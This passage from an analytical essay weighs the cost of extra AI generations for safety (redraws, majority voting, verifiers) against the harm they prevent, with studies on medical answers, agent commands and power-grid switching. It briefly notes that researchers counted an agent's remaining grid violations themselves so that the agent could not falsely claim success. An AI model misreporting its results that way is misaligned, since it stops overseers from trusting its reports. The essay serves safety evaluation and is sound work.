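| Same capability, cost falls 10-fold a year | 19 cents | 1.9 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Same capability, cost falls 5-fold a year | 19 cents | 3.8 cents | 0.8 cents |
| Same model, price falls 7% a year | 19 cents | 18 cents | 17 cents |
| Always the newest model | 19 cents | 29 cents | 43 cents |

These are list prices, and the provider's own cost also depends on whether it has spare chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If demand keeps using up new capacity that quickly, an extra generation will still displace paying customers' requests, however cheap each token becomes.

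If Epoch AI is right, the provider can still benefit by using its newest model for the first generation and a cheaper model with last year's capability for the second. If the price of a given level of capability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the second generation would add 10% to 20% to the bill instead of 96%. This would suit a system that needs a replacement after a filter blocks the first answer, because a slightly weaker answer is usually better than none. It would suit consensus sampling less well, because a large gap in ability makes the two models less likely to give the same answer.

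## When the expected harm justifies the extra compute

Falling prices make a second generation cheaper, but whether it is worth buying still depends on how much harm it prevents. An operator can express both the cost and the prevented harm in dollars per request and compare them.

### The decision rule

Let p₀ be the probability that a request causes harm with the operator's existing safeguards in place, p₁ the probability once the operator adds safety sampling, and H the size of the harm in dollars. Sampling pays for itself when

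(p₀ − p₁) × H > C + W + a × V

C is the cost of the extra compute, W is the cost of the extra waiting, a is the increase in the share of requests that get no answer, and V is the value of an answer. Dividing the right-hand side by H gives the break-even risk reduction, the fall in the probability of harm per request at which the benefit equals the cost.

For the long-reasoning request priced earlier, C is about $0.19. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour and waiting for the slower of two generations adds 19% to a 108-second wait, the extra 21 seconds cost $0.17. If abstention leaves 1% more requests unanswered and an answer is worth $5, that adds $0.05, for a total of $0.41.

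| Size of the harm | Break-even, compute only | The same, as odds | Break-even with waiting and abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 0.19% | 1 in 530 | 0.41% |
| $10,000 | 0.0019% | 1 in 53,000 | 0.0041% |
| $1 million | 0.000019% | 1 in 5.3 million | 0.000041% |

The abstention term is negative when the system redraws only after a filter blocks the first answer. If a good answer is worth $5, a 19-cent redraw pays for itself when about 4% of redraws produce one, even if redrawing prevents no harm.

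The operator has to measure p₀ with the cheaper safeguards already in place. Suppose one request in 10,000 would cause a $10,000 harm, so the expected harm is $1 per request. A second generation that halves the risk saves 50 cents and costs 19 cents. But if a classifier costing a fortieth of a cent already catches 90% of the harmful answers, only 10 cents of expected harm remain. Halving that saves 5 cents, and even eliminating it would save less than the second generation costs. In this example, testing sampling on a model without the classifier would overstate its value tenfold.

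If the remaining expected harm, p₀ × H, is less than what a safeguard costs, the safeguard isn't worth adding, however well it works.

### Ten million requests a day

A service that handles ten million long-reasoning requests a day would pay an extra $1.9 million a day, or about $690 million a year, to sample every request twice. To recover that expense, the second samples would have to prevent 190 harms of $10,000 each day, or about two harms of $1 million.

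Sampling 1% of the requests twice would cost $19,000 a day. Having a small classifier read every request to choose that 1% would add about $2,500. The service would then break even by preventing about two $10,000 harms a day, or one $1 million harm every six or seven weeks.

The saving depends on how well the classifier separates harmful requests from the rest. If the flagged 1% of requests contains 90% of the harmful ones, a flagged request is about 900 times as likely to cause harm as an unflagged one. A second generation costs 19 cents in either case, but it is worth about 900 times as much on a flagged request.

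### Casual chat

Most failures in casual chat are mild, such as a rude reply or a bad film recommendation. If such a failure does $1 of harm, a 19-cent generation breaks even only if it prevents one in 19% of requests, and such failures are probably rarer than that. But chat requests often need less reasoning, so a second generation often costs less. For OpenAI's sample request on GPT-6 Sol, it costs about 1.2 cents, so it would break even if it prevented a $1 failure in about 1.2% of requests.

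A few conversations could end in a death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values preventing one death at $14.2 million. At that value, sampling all ten million daily requests at 19 cents each is worth the cost if it prevents about one death a week. Sampling only the flagged 1% would need to prevent one every two years.

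It is unclear whether safety sampling would prevent harm that builds up gradually. A conversation may deepen someone's despair over weeks without any single reply looking much worse than the alternatives. Kalai and colleagues say their account of unsafe outputs leaves out harms that arise from multiple interactions.

### Medical advice

The evidence so far for sampling on medical questions is discouraging, even though the serious harm and frequent errors involved make them seem a good use for it. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Choosing a wrong option counted as a high-risk error if a radiologist had judged that acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. For eight of the models, the researchers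 also compared a single answer with a majority vote over up to 20 samples.

| What changed | Models | High-risk errors before | High-risk errors after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote, no reference material | 8 | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Majority vote, with retrieved articles | 8 | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Retrieved articles added, single answer | 34 | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| Clinicians' evidence added, single answer | 34 | 12.0% | 2.6% |

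The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the evidence, so the last row is an upper limit on how much good reference material can help. The gains from voting are about as large as their standard errors, so the true effect could be zero.

If the gain from extra sampling with retrieved articles is real, it could still justify the cost. Nineteen extra samples at 19 cents each cost $3.61, so reducing high-risk errors by half a percentage point costs about $720 per error avoided. That is cheap if every such error injures someone, but if doctors catch 99 out of 100, the cost rises to about $72,000 per injury avoided. Retrieval itself is much better value. If the articles add 5,000 tokens to the prompt, they cost two cents at Claude Opus 5.5's rates, or less than a dollar per high-risk error avoided.

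Voting does little because different models make some of the same errors. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions, 18 to 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error when they had no reference material. Wind and colleagues tried four groups of three models each. All three models in a group chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions, and the groups did slightly worse on average than their best members.

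Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied cases where every sample agrees. They drew eight answers from Qwen3-8B to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed on 746 questions (59%), and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder set of expert questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A system that answers whenever its samples agree would return all of these wrong answers.

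The proposed remedy, ProbeGuard, tests the agreement among the model's eight answers. The model writes search queries for evidence against its own answer, and the system retrieves documents and asks for all eight answers again. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed 14% to 26.5% of the time when it was wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of the time when it was correct. ProbeGuard combines this test with a measure of whether the eight explanations support one another, and answers only when the combined score is high enough. It answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, with an error rate of 9.0%.

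The challenge takes a median of 114 seconds and 4,381 output tokens, or about nine cents at Opus 5.5's rates. Abstention costs more. If a clinician spends five minutes on each withheld question at $120 an hour, the referrals cost about $4.50 per unanimous question, fifty times as much as the compute. Wrong answers fall from 13.4 to about 5 per 100 questions asked, so each one avoided costs roughly $54. That seems worth paying, provided the clinicians answer the referred questions correctly.

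However, clinicians don't reliably catch a model's errors. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians who saw wrong suggestions lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, even though they had training in AI.

### Code and agent actions that are hard to reverse

For the agent step priced earlier, with 100,000 tokens of context, a second generation adds 4.6 cents. If the agent is about to run a command that could erase a company's only copy of a database, which would cost the company $100,000, the second generation breaks even by preventing the loss once in 2.2 million such commands. If the company has a backup that costs $50 to restore, the second generation has to prevent a mistake once in about 1,100 commands. Backups may therefore be a better investment than sampling, and they work whatever caused the mistake.

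Most of an agent's steps are easy to undo. If five steps in a 200-step session are irreversible, drawing a second generation for those five costs 23 cents, compared with $9.20 for all 200. Nobody is waiting on an unattended agent, so W is close to zero.

The way the system chooses between actions matters too. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a system samples several actions and has a verifier check each one several times. With three actions and two checks each, it makes nine model calls. Majority voting was given the same number of calls but used them all to sample actions. As the number of calls grew, the success rate on simulated household tasks rose faster with the verifier than with majority voting. The test measured whether the agent completed its task, so it is only indirect evidence about safety.

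Some systems predict the outcome of an action before taking it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes agents that act only when a model predicts success. This check improved their results on web tasks and prevented catastrophic actions. For code, a model can write a mock test report for each candidate patch and select the best patch before anyone runs the real tests. Where possible, running real tests on an isolated copy is more trustworthy than prediction. Prediction is most useful when a real test would cause the harm, as with sending a payment.

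### Power-grid switching

In extreme fire weather, utilities sometimes switch off power lines to keep them from starting wildfires. Grid operators then have little time to decide whether disconnecting a few more lines would relieve overloads elsewhere. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to propose which additional lines to disconnect.

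Their system draws several plans for each situation. It discards any that it can't parse, that involve unavailable lines or that disconnect more lines than the limit, which was three in most tests. It simulates the rest with a simplified model of the grid and, optionally, with a full calculation that includes voltages. It picks the plan with the best score for cost, voltage or a mix of the two. If no plan passes, it uses a safe default such as doing nothing.

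On a standard test network with 118 nodes, the untrained model's plans failed the full simulation half the time. Training cut the failure rate to below 10%, and a small conventional neural network had the lowest rate. These gains come from training rather than from drawing several plans. Chehade and Zhu don't separately report how much the extra draws help, or how much money or time they take. They say only that compute rises in proportion to the number of plans, and that the system can draw plans in parallel and stop early.

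Extra plans must cost little, because each is a short list of lines and GPT-4.1 mini doesn't write hidden reasoning first. At Opus 5.5's rates, a 2,000-token description and a 50-token plan would cost 0.9 cents, and each further plan about 0.14 cents. Even if every plan needed 9,000 reasoning tokens, nine extra plans would cost about $1.71. If a blackout would cost $1 million, they would pay for themselves by reducing its probability by about two in a million.

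Extra plans mainly reduce the chance that the system does nothing, just as redrawing does after a filter blocks an answer. If each plan independently has a 5% chance of failing, drawing two reduces the chance of having no usable plan from 5% to 0.25%. That reduction matters more here than in a chat service, because the overload continues while the system does nothing. If a usable plan is worth $10,000, the second draw is worth $475.

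A system can also test alternatives without generating each one. *RestoreBench* (2026) describes a tool that applies selected permitted manoeuvres to copies of the grid, runs the same solver on each and gives the agent a ranked list. This uses compute for simulation instead of for reasoning tokens.

Simulation can't make up for a lack of good candidates, though. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent that checked its proposals by simulation fully repaired 17 of 39 faulty grids. It repaired 8 of the 13 grids with 14 nodes but only 3 of the 13 with 57, and real transmission grids can have thousands. The simulation prevented false claims of success, because the researchers counted the remaining violations themselves instead of relying on the agent's report.

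### How regulators value harm

*The Green Book 2026*, the British government's guide to appraising public spending, explains that a figure like the American $14.2 million values small changes in the risk of death. It is not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The guide adds that leaving the value out would treat human safety as worth nothing.

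For harms that shorten a life, officials can value the years lost instead. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026), the economist W. Kip Viscusi estimates that each year is worth $600,000 to $800,000, using fatality rates by industry and occupation. At $700,000 per year, 19-cent generations break even if they save one year of life per 3.7 million requests.

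British safety law favours safety more strongly than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Under that judgment, an employer may decline a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a probability of one in 100,000 a year. Eliminating that risk over the plant's remaining 25 years is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. Because the consequences are so severe, the company might reasonably have to spend up to ten times that, or about £93,000.

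This multiple has no fixed formula, but HSE's rules of thumb are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Applied by analogy to safety sampling, a factor of 10 would lower the break-even reduction for a $10,000 harm from 0.0019% to 0.00019%.

### Who bears the harm and who pays

The company pays for a second generation, but the harm it prevents would often fall on someone else. Suppose an unsafe answer does $10,000 of harm to a stranger, and lawsuits and lost customers cost the company only 5% of that. The company loses $500, so its break-even reduction in risk is 0.038%, twenty times the figure for society as a whole. Sampling that reduces the risk by an amount between those two figures would benefit the public, but the company has no financial reason to buy it.

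The HSE test deals with part of this gap by counting all reductions in risk to workers and the public as benefits, whether or not the company gains from them. But it counts only the company's own costs, so it would leave out a user's extra 21 seconds of waiting, even though that time is worth almost as much as the compute in the earlier example. A full social calculation should include the waiting time, because users bear the burden of delays and refusals.

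The break-even point also depends on which company does the sampling. If a provider with spare machines can run the second generation for three cents on average, as in the earlier estimate, it breaks even when sampling lowers the probability of a $10,000 harm by 0.0003 percentage points. A customer who pays the list price needs a reduction about six times as large, but is more likely to know whether the answer will be used for something high-stakes, such as a prescription.

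### Objections to pricing catastrophic harm

Some people object to putting a price on life, but a recent American dispute suggests that refusing to do so can reduce the weight given to lives as well as increase it. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing air pollution, saying the estimates were too uncertain. It had previously valued a life at about $11.7 million, as Lubin reports in *Trump team accused of lowering the dollar value of human life*. Critics said the agency had in effect set the value at zero, because it would still calculate what the rules cost companies. The agency replied that leaving out a dollar figure didn't mean ignoring the health effects.

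Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act directs the agency to set pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health. A government that puts no price on life can therefore protect people more strictly than a cost comparison would, if the law sets the standard, or less strictly, if only the cost figures guide the decision.

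Another objection is that official values describe small risks spread across many people. Multiplying $14.2 million by a million deaths gives $14.2 trillion, but that figure leaves out the collapse of institutions and the loss of future generations. HSE accepts a similar limit, saying that a cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk or excuse a company from established good practice. An AI provider could do the same by setting a maximum acceptable risk and using the decision rule only below it.

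Very large harms also make the break-even figure useless as a test. For a $1 trillion harm, a 19-cent generation pays for itself if it lowers the probability of that harm by about two in ten trillion. Nobody could measure a reduction that small, and someone could claim one for almost any safeguard. The same argument would justify a third generation, or a hundredth. It is better to compare how much different safeguards reduce the same risk for the same money, and to ask whether there is any reason to expect sampling to help at all.

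Irreversible harm deserves some extra weight because a user who gets no answer can usually ask again later. When the probabilities are uncertain, waiting may also give the operator time to learn more. Both reasons favour abstaining before irreversible actions, except where delay also does permanent damage, as it could on an overloaded power grid.

### The cost of measuring rare failures

The rule is easy to apply once p₀ and p₁ are known, but they are hard to measure when failures are rare. If a system fails with probability p on each request, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000, an operator needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

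n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

Each test costs $0.389 for two long-reasoning generations and scoring by a small model, so 300,000 tests without a failure cost about $117,000, or about $58,000 at the half-price batch rate. If one failure turns up, the operator needs about 474,000 tests in total, which cost about $185,000 at full price. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than required, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 tests.

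Wang and colleagues use the same kind of test to decide when ProbeGuard may answer. They count the errors in a sample of questions and calculate how likely so few would be if the true error rate were above the limit. For a 15% limit, 19 questions without an error would give 95% confidence at a single threshold. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 questions without an error.

An operator also needs to know the difference between p₀ and p₁. Suppose sampling reduces the failure rate from 4 to 2 in 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with separate requests for each system would need about 1.2 million requests per system. The trial would cost around $690,000, and detecting a difference would not show that sampling reduces failures enough to break even.

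Someone also has to judge the answers. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, it will raise about 30 false alarms in 300,000 tests, few enough for people to check by hand. The unsafe answers it misses are harder to find. Paying people $1 per answer to read all of them would cost $300,000, more than twice as much as the compute.

A successful test applies only to requests like those in the test. Wang and colleagues could certify ProbeGuard on each of two sets of medical questions separately but not on the combined set, because the error rates differed. An attacker changes the mix of requests on purpose, and a new model changes the system, so a provider would have to repeat the test with each release. The service with ten million requests a day would spend $117,000 on sampling everything in about an hour and a half, while a company with 10,000 requests a day would take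 two months to spend that much.

Testing is much cheaper when an operator knows which kinds of requests are risky. If one request in 1,000 concerns drug doses, about 3,000 tests on dosing questions without a failure would show that fewer than one in 1,000 of those answers is unsafe. Dosing would then account for fewer than one unsafe answer per million requests of all kinds. The tests would cost about $1,200, but they would not measure the safety of answers to the other 999 requests in every 1,000.
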